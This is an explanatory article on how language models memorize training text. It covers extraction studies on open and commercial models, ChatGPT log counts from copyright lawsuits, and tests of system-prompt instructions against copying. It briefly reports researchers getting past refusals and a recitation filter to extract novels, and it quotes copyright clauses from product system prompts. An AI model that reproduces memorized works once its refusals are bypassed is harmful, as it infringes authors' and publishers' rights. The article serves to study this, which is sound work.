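# Why instructions fail to suppress memorized content, and what this shows about steering AI models

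## What does it mean for a model to memorize, and to be steerable?

In research on generative AI, a model has memorized a piece of training data if it encodes that piece closely enough to be able to reproduce it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and image models such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures. Most of what they learn is general, like grammar or the look of a cat, but all large models also retain some training examples exactly or almost exactly. This worries people whose personal details are in the training data, as well as authors and publishers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

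Memorized text is also a convenient test of how far people can control a model. Users and developers can tell a model in ordinary language not to reproduce a text, and anyone can then check whether the model followed that instruction by comparing its output with the original. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how a language model produces sentences and what it means for a passage to be "in" the model.

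### The probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If only two tokens have a non-negligible probability, a token whose logit is 2.2 higher than the other's gets about 90 percent, and one whose logit is 4.6 higher gets about 99 percent.

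A decoding rule then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most products instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more likely the draw is to pick the top-ranked token.

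Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at every step, it reproduces a 50-token passage in full with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, that probability falls to about 0.005. The correct token is still by far the most likely at each step, but the chance of a full copy is more than a hundred times smaller.

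A 0.005 probability of copying is still not safe. If *p* is the chance of a copy on one try, the chance of at least one copy in *n* independent tries with the same prompt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.005, a thousand tries have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one copy, and the expected number of copies is five. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs, and the observed frequencies matched it.

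| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole 50-token passage | Chance of at least one copy in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | practically certain |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | less than one in a thousand trillion | practically zero |

### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a sequence when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, make it far more likely to output that sequence than the alternatives. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three in 95 percent of rolls. Researchers generally cannot identify which weights hold a given page, so they infer memorization from the model's probabilities and outputs.

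The standard test of memorization prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether greedy decoding produces exactly the next 50 (the suffix). In the training data that *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, or about 25 words.

The test undercounts memorization because it checks only one output and gives a yes-or-no result. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. The greedy output matched the true text for 36 tokens. At the next step the true token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the true text. Yet random sampling from the model's 40 top-ranked tokens at each step would produce the whole suffix 16 percent of the time. Their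 alternative, probabilistic extraction, computes that percentage without sampling. The researcher runs the true passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens.

Researchers have to choose how likely a model must be to reproduce a passage before the passage counts as memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.1 percent, or roughly one copy per 1,000 prompts. A 50-token suffix reaches that threshold when its tokens have an average probability of about 0.87.

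Exact matching also rejects a copy with one changed comma, a difference no author or judge would care about. Near-verbatim matching accepts outputs that differ from the original by only a few token insertions, deletions or replacements, a count called the edit distance. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example using a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with probability 0.14, and including two close variants raises the total to 0.36.

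The opposite mistake is to treat predictable text as memorized text. In the extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a chat version of the open model OLMo 2 32B, which repeated training passages and unseen passages at equal rates. This shows only that the model can copy from its prompt. Short suffixes are a less obvious problem, because a model can sometimes predict them without having memorized them. The paper also tests the base version of OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5 percent of the training passages exactly, but the calibrated false-positive rate on text it could not have memorized was 1.8 percent. With 50-token suffixes,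 there were almost no false positives. A sound claim of memorization therefore requires evidence that the model gives the passage a higher probability than similar unseen text.

For long passages, even a very low probability can be evidence of memorization. In recent books matched by author to books in the training data, the most predictable 50-token passages had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B, an average of only 0.3 to 0.4 per token. A probability well above that range is evidence that a passage is stored in the model's weights, even if no user or practical test would ever reproduce it. At 10⁻²¹, a copy would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. By this measure, the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reproduce only 12.3 percent of the book word for word.

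Nearly all of these numbers share a limitation. The prefix test suits a base model, which is trained only to predict text and so continues whatever it receives. A chatbot answers the user instead, so it may not continue a prefix even if it has memorized the rest of the text.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People who argue about copying often misunderstand each other because they use one word for several things. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, distinguish three terms. Memorization is a property of the model that arises during training. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets the model to output memorized training data. Regurgitation is any output of memorized training data, whether or not the user wanted it.

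The distinction came up in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper showed GPT-4 producing long, nearly exact stretches of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts and that ordinary users do not do this. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this reply concerns extraction and does not address memorization, because a prompt can only bring out what training has already put in the model. This seems right, but it does not settle how often ordinary use produces copies. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have rarely studied how often regurgitation occurs, and most published figures come from deliberate attempts to extract text.

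A model can also produce a recognizable output without having memorized it. Cooper and Grimmelmann count Stable Diffusion's slightly grainy copy of a particular training photograph as memorization. They contrast it with a generated picture of Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No such picture existed, so the image model must have combined things it had learned separately. Text has a similar boundary between literal copying, which reproduces a work's wording, and non-literal copying, which reproduces its characters and events in other words. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model did not reproduce the book's text, but it gave the names of characters that the prompt had not mentioned.

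### What makes memorization likelier, and when it is welcome

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured what most affects memorization in the GPT-Neo models, whose training data are public. Among otherwise similar models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of test sequences completed exactly by the model by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the number of times a sequence occurred in the training data. To rule out that bigger models simply guess better, the team ran the same test on GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

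The largest of these GPT-Neo models had 6 billion parameters, which is small now, and the sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so the trends deserve more weight than the exact amounts of memorization. Those trends have held up in later work. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that confirm the effect of size. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates emitted ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed.

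Carlini and colleagues' third factor, the length of the prompt, differs from the other two because it changes how much memorized text a model reproduces, not how much it has memorized. With the same weights, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the test sequences when given a 50-token prompt and 65 percent when given 450 tokens. A longer prompt narrows down which text the model is continuing, so the model can reproduce passages that a shorter prompt doesn't elicit.

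Users want models to memorize some things. Somebody who asks for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" wants those words and would count a paraphrase as a mistake. Users also want names, dates, statutes and the first line of a national anthem reproduced exactly. The model assigns very high probability to these training sequences, as it does to other memorized text, and those probabilities don't distinguish a welcome quotation from an unwelcome page of a novel or private phone number. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat whether a memorized feature is desirable as a separate question from whether it is there. Anyone trying to suppress memorized content has to answer both questions, either for each passage or by a general rule.

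### Where control can act

Developers and users can intervene at four points, the first of which is the prompt. A user can type an instruction, and a developer can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Both change the context from which the model computes each next-token probability, but not the model itself. An instruction against copying therefore has to work by making the memorized tokens less likely as the model generates text.

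Further training changes the model itself. Instruction tuning teaches a base model to do what a prompt asks, and alignment training, often based on which answers people prefer, shapes what it will and will not do. Both aim at general behavior. Unlearning instead targets specific content in the weights and aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. An output filter is separate software that can compare the model's output with a list of protected texts and block a match before the user sees it.

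This division resembles one that engineers use. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of steering language models by whether they alter the input, the model's structure (including its weights), its internal state while it runs, or its output. The "output" methods mostly adjust how the model chooses tokens, whereas a filter inspects finished text. The "state" methods alter the model's intermediate calculations during one response and have no effect afterwards.

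A person using a chatbot normally has access to only one of these four points, the prompt, while the company behind it has access to all of them. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights and whatever they encode, but not the filter that a hosted service may have added.

Steerability is how reliably someone can move a model's behaviour to a chosen target using a given means of control. The definition specifies the means of control because a model may respond well to training and badly to prompts. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes steerability from producibility, which concerns what a model can generate at all. A model may be able to make the picture a user has in mind while the user fails to get it by prompting, and researchers have begun to measure such gaps. With memorized text, the model can produce the passage,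 and the goal is to keep it from doing so. Vafa and colleagues also observe that restricting a model to a single output trivially makes it perfectly steerable. Similarly, a model that refused every request would never copy anything, so a fair test of suppression has to record what else the model stops doing.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals. Suppression makes stored content unlikely to appear, while removal eliminates the data's influence on the weights so that nobody can recover the content from them. Removal is hard because a model, unlike a database, has no entry to delete. The dependable method is to take the material out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is usually too expensive. Even then, a model that had never seen a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might draw something very like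 him from everything else it had learned.

Prompts and output filters can only suppress memorized content, because they do not change the weights. Further training and unlearning do change the weights, so they might suppress the content or remove it, and an ordinary test of outputs cannot show which. If a model produces a passage that clears a matched threshold, that is evidence that the passage is in the model, but a failure to clear it is not evidence that the passage is absent, as Cooper and colleagues stress about their own matched comparison. A different prompt or decoding rule might still bring the passage out.

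## How much memorized text can today's models reproduce?

Researchers have recovered entire novels from language models, nearly word for word. In a copyright case, an expert for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the news organizations suing the company and found 24 verbatim copies. Both kinds of result are fairly reliable, though lawyers tend to cite one as if it ruled out the other. The first measures how much text researchers can extract from a model, and the second measures how often copied text appears in users' conversations.

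### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues, who tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include bestsellers, obscure books and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They applied probabilistic extraction every ten characters from the start of each book to the end, with the usual 50-token prefix and suffix. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's "coverage" is the share of its text that is in at least one suffix the model would produce with at least a chosen probability. The table gives coverage for two novels in three models, all trained on both.

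| Model | Book | Produced at least 1 time in 100 | At least 1 time in 10 | At least 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
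| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Averages hide this spread. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the whole of Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. AI companies often cite low averages in court to argue that memorization is a rare bug. That is a fair description for most books, since most models reproduced little beyond the copyright notice from most of the 200 titles. But copyright law applies to particular works, and an average of 0.6 percent doesn't show how much of any one work a model has memorized.

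Models of similar size also differ in how much they memorize. *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, had 49 percent coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, 6 percent in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Within Meta's series, newer versions generally memorized more of a given book than older versions of the same size. Some of this variation must come from developers' training choices, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates. Repetition on the web probably explains some of it too. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that websites quote repeatedly.

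The numbers also depend on how much of the book the researcher includes in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. But the team could not extract some sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prompt length it tried, even though the model had trained on the book.

The coverage test supplies genuine text at every step, so someone using it to copy a novel would already need half the text. High coverage therefore does not mean that anyone could extract the whole book in one piece. To test that, Cooper and colleagues tried a continuous run with the most heavily memorized case. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and then fed it only its own output. It generated the entire 304-page book, with differences mostly in spacing,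 capitalization and italics. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. The run also required a base model and full control over how the program picks tokens, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

### Completing a book the model never saw

A model can complete passages from a book it did not train on, so a match does not prove that the book was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. It still completed text in four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In those places Coates was quoting well-known words, including the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 had almost certainly learned from other sources.

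The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. The models again reproduced copyright notices and popular quotations, but nothing else. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one of about 62,000 passages had even a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of appearing, and only with the longer prompts.

Models can therefore correctly guess wording they never saw in training mainly when it is short or formulaic, like the ten-token suffixes that OLMo 2 sometimes completed. The chance of guessing 50 tokens of distinctive prose is too small to matter. It is harder to determine where a memorized passage came from. If a chatbot outputs 30 words that match a newspaper article, they may be the newspaper's own words or a politician's statement that hundreds of outlets printed.

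### Commercial models

Results from base models may not carry over to commercial chatbots, which can refuse requests and may filter their output. How much text models reproduce also matters legally. In two 2025 US rulings that accepted AI training as fair use, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown models reproducing substantial parts of their books.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of a book, asked the model to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. They measured the share of the book that appeared in the output in the right order and nearly word for word. Only matches of at least 100 words count, so stock phrases and lucky guesses don't.

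Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Gemini produced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, including one near-verbatim stretch of 9,070 words, and Grok produced 70.3 percent. The Gemini run cost $2.44 and the Grok run $8.16. The other two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, refused at first. After the researchers got past the refusals, they recovered anywhere from almost whole books to nothing.

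These are best cases. The team tried nine combinations of settings for Gemini on this same novel and reported the one that recovered the most text. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off some early runs, and the team then changed its setup, so Gemini's compliance reflects how it responded to the opening request more than how the whole product behaves. Grok refused to continue partway through *1984*. Most of the experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10 percent or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. None of the four models gave a recognizable continuation of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, a lesser-known book.

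Ten percent or less of a book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. The researchers also noticed non-literal copying, in which output that did not match a book's text often kept its characters, plot elements and themes, but they did not measure how often this happened.

Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the four models, because they used different settings for each. They also treat their figures as a lower bound, since changing how they prompted GPT-4.1 produced more text from the same books. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the results may not apply to them. Larger models tend to memorize more, but developers can also remove more duplicates from the training data and strengthen refusals and filters. The study does show that, as of 2025, ordinary commercial training had left at least one whole novel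 largely recoverable on request from two major products.

### What ordinary users receive

Few people ask a chatbot for a novel page by page, and until recently there was little evidence about how often memorized text turns up in normal use, because only the companies have the conversations. Copyright lawsuits have changed that. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the *New York Times*'s, went to a single judge in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI then had to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

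The table below combines figures that OpenAI gave on the same day in September 2026. Some come from its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the news organizations' cases, and the others from OpenAI (2026), in the authors' case. The opposing experts' results appear as OpenAI reported them.

| Who searched | What they examined | What they found |
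|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million chats, for the news plaintiffs' works | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million chats, for 212 books | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies |
| The authors' side | 108 million chats, for the authors' books | 31 copies |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 news works | No copies |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying of 19 news works | 2.3% of the text on average |
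| The publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of works; under 4.4% of each on average |
| The authors' expert | More than 5.3 million prompts designed to force copying | A longest passage of 1,899 words |

The copies in ordinary chats were short as well as rare. The longest from a news organization was 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book excerpts had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. Copies were rare even allowing for random variation, since a count of 24 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 15 to 36 per 20 million. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates as low or lower. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in October, when it opposed the publishers' motion.

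The publishers mainly object to the sample. In July 2026, before either of those briefs, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it for any purpose. They originally wanted 120 million chats. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and that it replaced more than 1.7 million of the chats selected for the sample. OpenAI first delivered the logs with 19 billion redactions, which the court called "unusable", and supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The publishers also say that OpenAI already had 78 million searchable chats and had run searches for their content, but the details are blacked out in the public version of their motion. OpenAI had publicly opposed an order to keep deleted chats, saying it would compromise users' privacy.

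The replaced chats are about 9 percent of the sample, so they would have had to contain copies at more than ten times the rate of the others to double the count. That seems unlikely for memorized text. The deleted conversations are a more serious gap. People who delete their chats, or who use a mode that does not save them, may ask for different things from everyone else, and nobody can search those chats. The paper's larger search is somewhat reassuring because it found an even lower rate for books, but it overlapped with the 20 million and may have the same gaps.

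ChatGPT can quote from an article it fetches from the web, which *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes from reconstructing text from a model's weights. The News Plaintiffs also argue that the replacements left too few web-fetching conversations in the sample. If they are right, the sample understates how much news text ChatGPT shows its users, but this would not make the count of memorized passages wrong.

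The court has not yet decided how this affects fair use. Both sides in the authors' case had finished their written arguments by late November 2026, and a hearing was still to come, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

### Recoverable text and received text

A memorized passage appears in a chat log only if a user writes something that leads towards it, the model continues the passage instead of refusing or paraphrasing, and any output filter lets it through. Extraction studies deliberately create the first condition. A search of logs averages over everyone who wanted a recipe, a cover letter or help with code, and most of those conversations have nothing to do with newspaper articles.

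The rate in the logs is therefore how often users head towards a memorized passage multiplied by how often they then receive it. The 24 copies work out at 1.2 per million chats. That rate would result if one chat in 100,000 headed towards one of the publishers' articles and ChatGPT copied it 12 percent of the time, or if one chat in 100 did so and ChatGPT copied 0.012 percent of the time. ChatGPT would be a very different product in each case, but the log count is consistent with both. The 68,000 outputs without a single copy point towards the lower copying rate, although asking about an article is not the same as asking for its text.

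The count also covers only works belonging to the organizations that sued. It leaves out every other newspaper, song lyric, web page and piece of code that the models trained on, so it is not the rate at which ChatGPT reproduces training data in general. Comparing ordinary answers with the whole web is a different measurement. At 1.2 per million, a single user would rarely receive a copy, but the company would produce about 12,000 copies from these publishers alone over ten billion conversations.

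The models may have memorized a lot of text even though the rate in the logs is low. OpenAI attributes the low rate to several measures, including removing duplicates from the training data, training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering outputs. Only the first of these reduces what a model memorizes. The 1,899-word passage that OpenAI reported in its own brief came from *A Game of Thrones*, and no model produces that many consecutive words of a novel by chance. The models in the case range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the figures are not direct evidence about the systems OpenAI has released since.

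So OpenAI is probably right that ChatGPT's users very rarely receive the plaintiffs' text, and the researchers are right that some models' weights contain large parts of some books. A publisher worried about lost readers should care mostly about what users receive. Cooper and colleagues themselves doubt that people will use models to pirate books, since there are easier ways. What can be recovered matters more to a court deciding whether a downloadable model is itself a copy of a novel, because anyone who downloads the model gets everything in its weights.

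The difference also affects how to test an instruction not to copy. If OpenAI had added such an instruction to all 20 million of those conversations, the instruction could have prevented at most 24 short copies of the publishers' text, and even one that did nothing would have looked almost perfect. A meaningful test has to use prompts that make the model reproduce memorized text when the instruction is absent.

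## Does telling a language model not to copy stop it?

Telling a chatbot not to copy usually makes it copy less, but doesn't reliably stop it. Four teams tested such instructions in work published between 2023 and 2025, and some copying remained in all four tests. The reduction ranged from none to almost complete, and much of that variation comes from how the teams set up their tests.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots everyday writing tasks and measured how much of each answer already existed on the web. The other three teams gave a model part of an existing text and had the model continue it. De Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, used famous speeches and articles. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, used novels. Wei, Shi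 and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, used news articles they had first trained the model on.

| Test | Model | Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerni and colleagues | Llama 3.1 models | Share of text that matches the web | About 16% | About 6% |
| Aerni and colleagues | GPT and Claude models | Share of text that matches the web | Varies by model | At least 3 points lower |
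| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B (base model) | Passages continued almost exactly | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B (base model) | Passages continued almost exactly | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tulu 2 70B (instruction-tuned) | Passages continued almost exactly | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, trained further on news | Comparisons won against other methods | 19.6% | 54.1% |
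| De Wynter and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Share of text that is original | 70.6% | 99.1% |
| De Wynter and colleagues | GPT-4 | Share of text that is original | 53.4% | 68.8% |
| De Wynter and colleagues | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Share of text that is original | 79.1% | 81.0% |

In the last four rows, a higher number means less copying. The measures differ too much for anyone to rank the instructions across tests.

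### Ordinary requests

Aerni and colleagues collected 3,696 realistic prompts covering 15 tasks, such as writing travel blogs, tutorials, film reviews and recommendation letters. They gave the prompts to eleven chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and searched for matches to each answer in ten terabytes of web text, which stood in for the companies' undisclosed training data. They counted a stretch of text as a match if at least 50 characters, or about nine words, appeared verbatim in the web text. Matches made up about 7 percent of the text from Google's Gemini 1.5 models and just over 15 percent of the text from Claude 3 Opus, with the other models in between. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots.

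This is a much looser test than searching chat logs for particular publishers' articles, so it finds much more. Some 50-character matches are distinctive phrases that occur on only a handful of web pages. Others are phrases anybody might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". When the models wrote about news events from after their training, they still produced a little over half as much matching text as for events they had trained on. A good part of the overlap is therefore common phrasing and not memory of a particular source.

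The team tested the instructions on 220 prompts from 11 of the tasks, because repeating the whole study would have cost too much. Their system prompt told the model that originality was its "primary goal" and that anyone searching online for a few words of its answer should find no match. Although no writer could meet that demand literally, the share of matching text fell by about ten percentage points for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three for the GPT and Claude models.

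For comparison, the team tried a general assistant prompt adapted from the one Anthropic published for Claude 3 Opus in July 2024. It doesn't mention copying, yet it too produced a small, consistent fall in copying. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a system prompt at all. The team removed refusals before measuring, so the falls reflect changes in wording rather than refusals to do the task. They did not score whether the reworded answers were as good as the originals.

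### Why the longest copies survive a falling average

The instruction against copying had much less effect on long copies. Without it, roughly one answer in 40 contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. The general assistant prompt had no effect on matches longer than about 100 characters. The instruction against copying shortened the longest matches, but models still sometimes reproduced 600 to 700 characters, which is more than 100 words of ordinary prose.

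The average can fall while long copies remain because a rare long copy hardly affects it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 2,000 characters each, and one contains a 700-character copy. That copy adds only 0.035 percentage points to the average. A fall from 16 to 6 percent must therefore come almost entirely from shorter matches, which are the most likely to be stock phrases.

For copyright, the long copies matter most. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) treat a copy of more than 160 characters as a potential infringement in Europe, a limit they borrow from a German law on material that users upload to websites. A 600-character copy is nearly four times that length. But some long matches are hard to avoid. Aerni and colleagues looked at the longest match that each of nine models produced without an instruction not to copy, and six of the nine matches contained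 code. A server configuration needs certain lines to work, even if the model is told to be original.

The test is also too small to show how much rarer the instruction made long copies. If the team drew five answers per prompt, as in their main study, each model gave 1,100 answers under the instruction. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a long copy, they would need about 30,000 answers from a model with no long copies among them. A few examples are enough to show that long copies still occur, so that finding is secure. The apparent drop in the maximum length, from over 1,100 characters to about 700, could partly be luck, because the longest match in a smaller sample tends to be shorter.

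### When the prompt contains part of the text

Unlike a request for a travel blog, the opening of a memorized passage leads a model towards that particular passage. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured this difference in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, using three open base models whose training data they could search in full. Prompting with the openings of training documents produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim text as prompting with ordinary sentences. They didn't test instructions, but their result explains why copying is harder to prevent with an instruction when the prompt already contains part of the text.

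Chen and colleagues set a task of this harder kind. They gave models 200 words from one of 16 well-known novels and counted how often the models reproduced the next 50 words almost exactly, with roughly four-fifths matching in order. When they added a reminder that the model "should not copy content from copyright-protected works in any form", literal copying by Llama 3 70B went from 10.5 to 11.0 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

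This apparently complete failure is less telling than it looks because Llama 3 70B was a base model, as were two of the other three models in the test, so the reminder was just more text for them to continue. The rest of the prompt encouraged copying. It gave four worked examples of passages from famous works with their continuations, and one version asked for a completion "based on the text of a famous work". The reminder also didn't apply to some of the passages, such as the lines from *Moby-Dick* that Chen and colleagues print as an example, because the book's copyright expired long ago.

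The fourth model, Tulu 2 70B, is an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 and had less discouraging results. Its literal copying fell from 1.0 to 0.7 percent, or from about 23 of the 2,274 prompts to 16, which could again be chance. The team also had the models write stories from a short description of a scene in a novel, and on this task the reminder seemed to help Tulu a little. The share of its stories that reused more than five of the novel's main events fell from 2.8 to 2.0 percent, and the share that reused more than three of the novel's character names fell from 4.6 to 3.3 percent. Tulu's score on factual questions about the books stayed the same.

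Chen and colleagues conclude that the reminder made no significant difference to any model, including Tulu. This is right for the base models, but Tulu's copying fell by more than a quarter on all three measures, which suggests a weak effect that the test was too small to confirm. One instruction-tuned model is also very little evidence about chatbots in general. Testing Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B would not have helped much either, because it copied in only 0.2 percent of cases without the reminder, or about five prompts, so there was almost no copying to prevent.

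The story-writing task also tests whether instructions prevent copying, because its prompts asked for an original story even without the reminder. One version, which *ISACL* (2025) reprints, asked for a story "distinct from any existing copyrighted novels". GPT-4 Turbo still reused more than three of a novel's character names in 4.5 percent of its stories, not counting names already in the prompt.

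Some early instruction-tuned models copied much less when told not to. De Wynter and colleagues had three OpenAI models continue 15 extracts from the middle of famous speeches and articles, with and without an instruction that described the model as a creative writer and told it to depart from the actual continuation if there was one. They checked the results with online plagiarism detectors. With the instruction, the number of texts flagged by most of the detectors fell from 5 of 15 to 1 for ChatGPT, from 13 to 4 for GPT-4 and from 9 to 2 for GPT-3.

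These are large improvements on a small sample, and they depend on how one counts. The number of texts that at least one detector flagged fell from 15 to 9 for GPT-4, but only from 10 to 9 for ChatGPT, and it rose from 11 to 12 for GPT-3. The scoring also favoured short answers, because the team counted any text below a detector's minimum length as completely original. A one-sentence refusal would have scored 100 percent. ChatGPT's 99.1 percent may be a real achievement, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of it came from good new writing.

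### Copyright clauses in real products

Companies have put instructions not to copy into their products. Wei and colleagues tested six such instructions, including three clauses from system prompts used in 2023 and 2024.

- GitHub Copilot's clause told the model to decline requests for copyrighted content such as news articles, song lyrics and books, and to offer a summary or something similar instead. It allowed requests for code, which it described as uncopyrightable, although code can be under copyright.
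- Databricks' clause for its open model DBRX stated that the model had not trained on copyrighted books, lyrics, poems or news articles. It told the model not to provide lyrics, poems or news articles and to send users to find them online or in a store.
- Bing Chat's clause was the shortest. It told the model not to reply with content that "violates copyrights for books, news articles, or song lyrics".

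The team wrote the other three instructions themselves. One of them only tells the model not to repeat "the information put in your context", meaning text in the prompt. A model could follow that instruction and still recite an article from memory. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a different defence against copying, gives the same wording as its example of a baseline system prompt. If such an instruction failed to stop copying, that would be weak evidence about instructions that mention memorized text.

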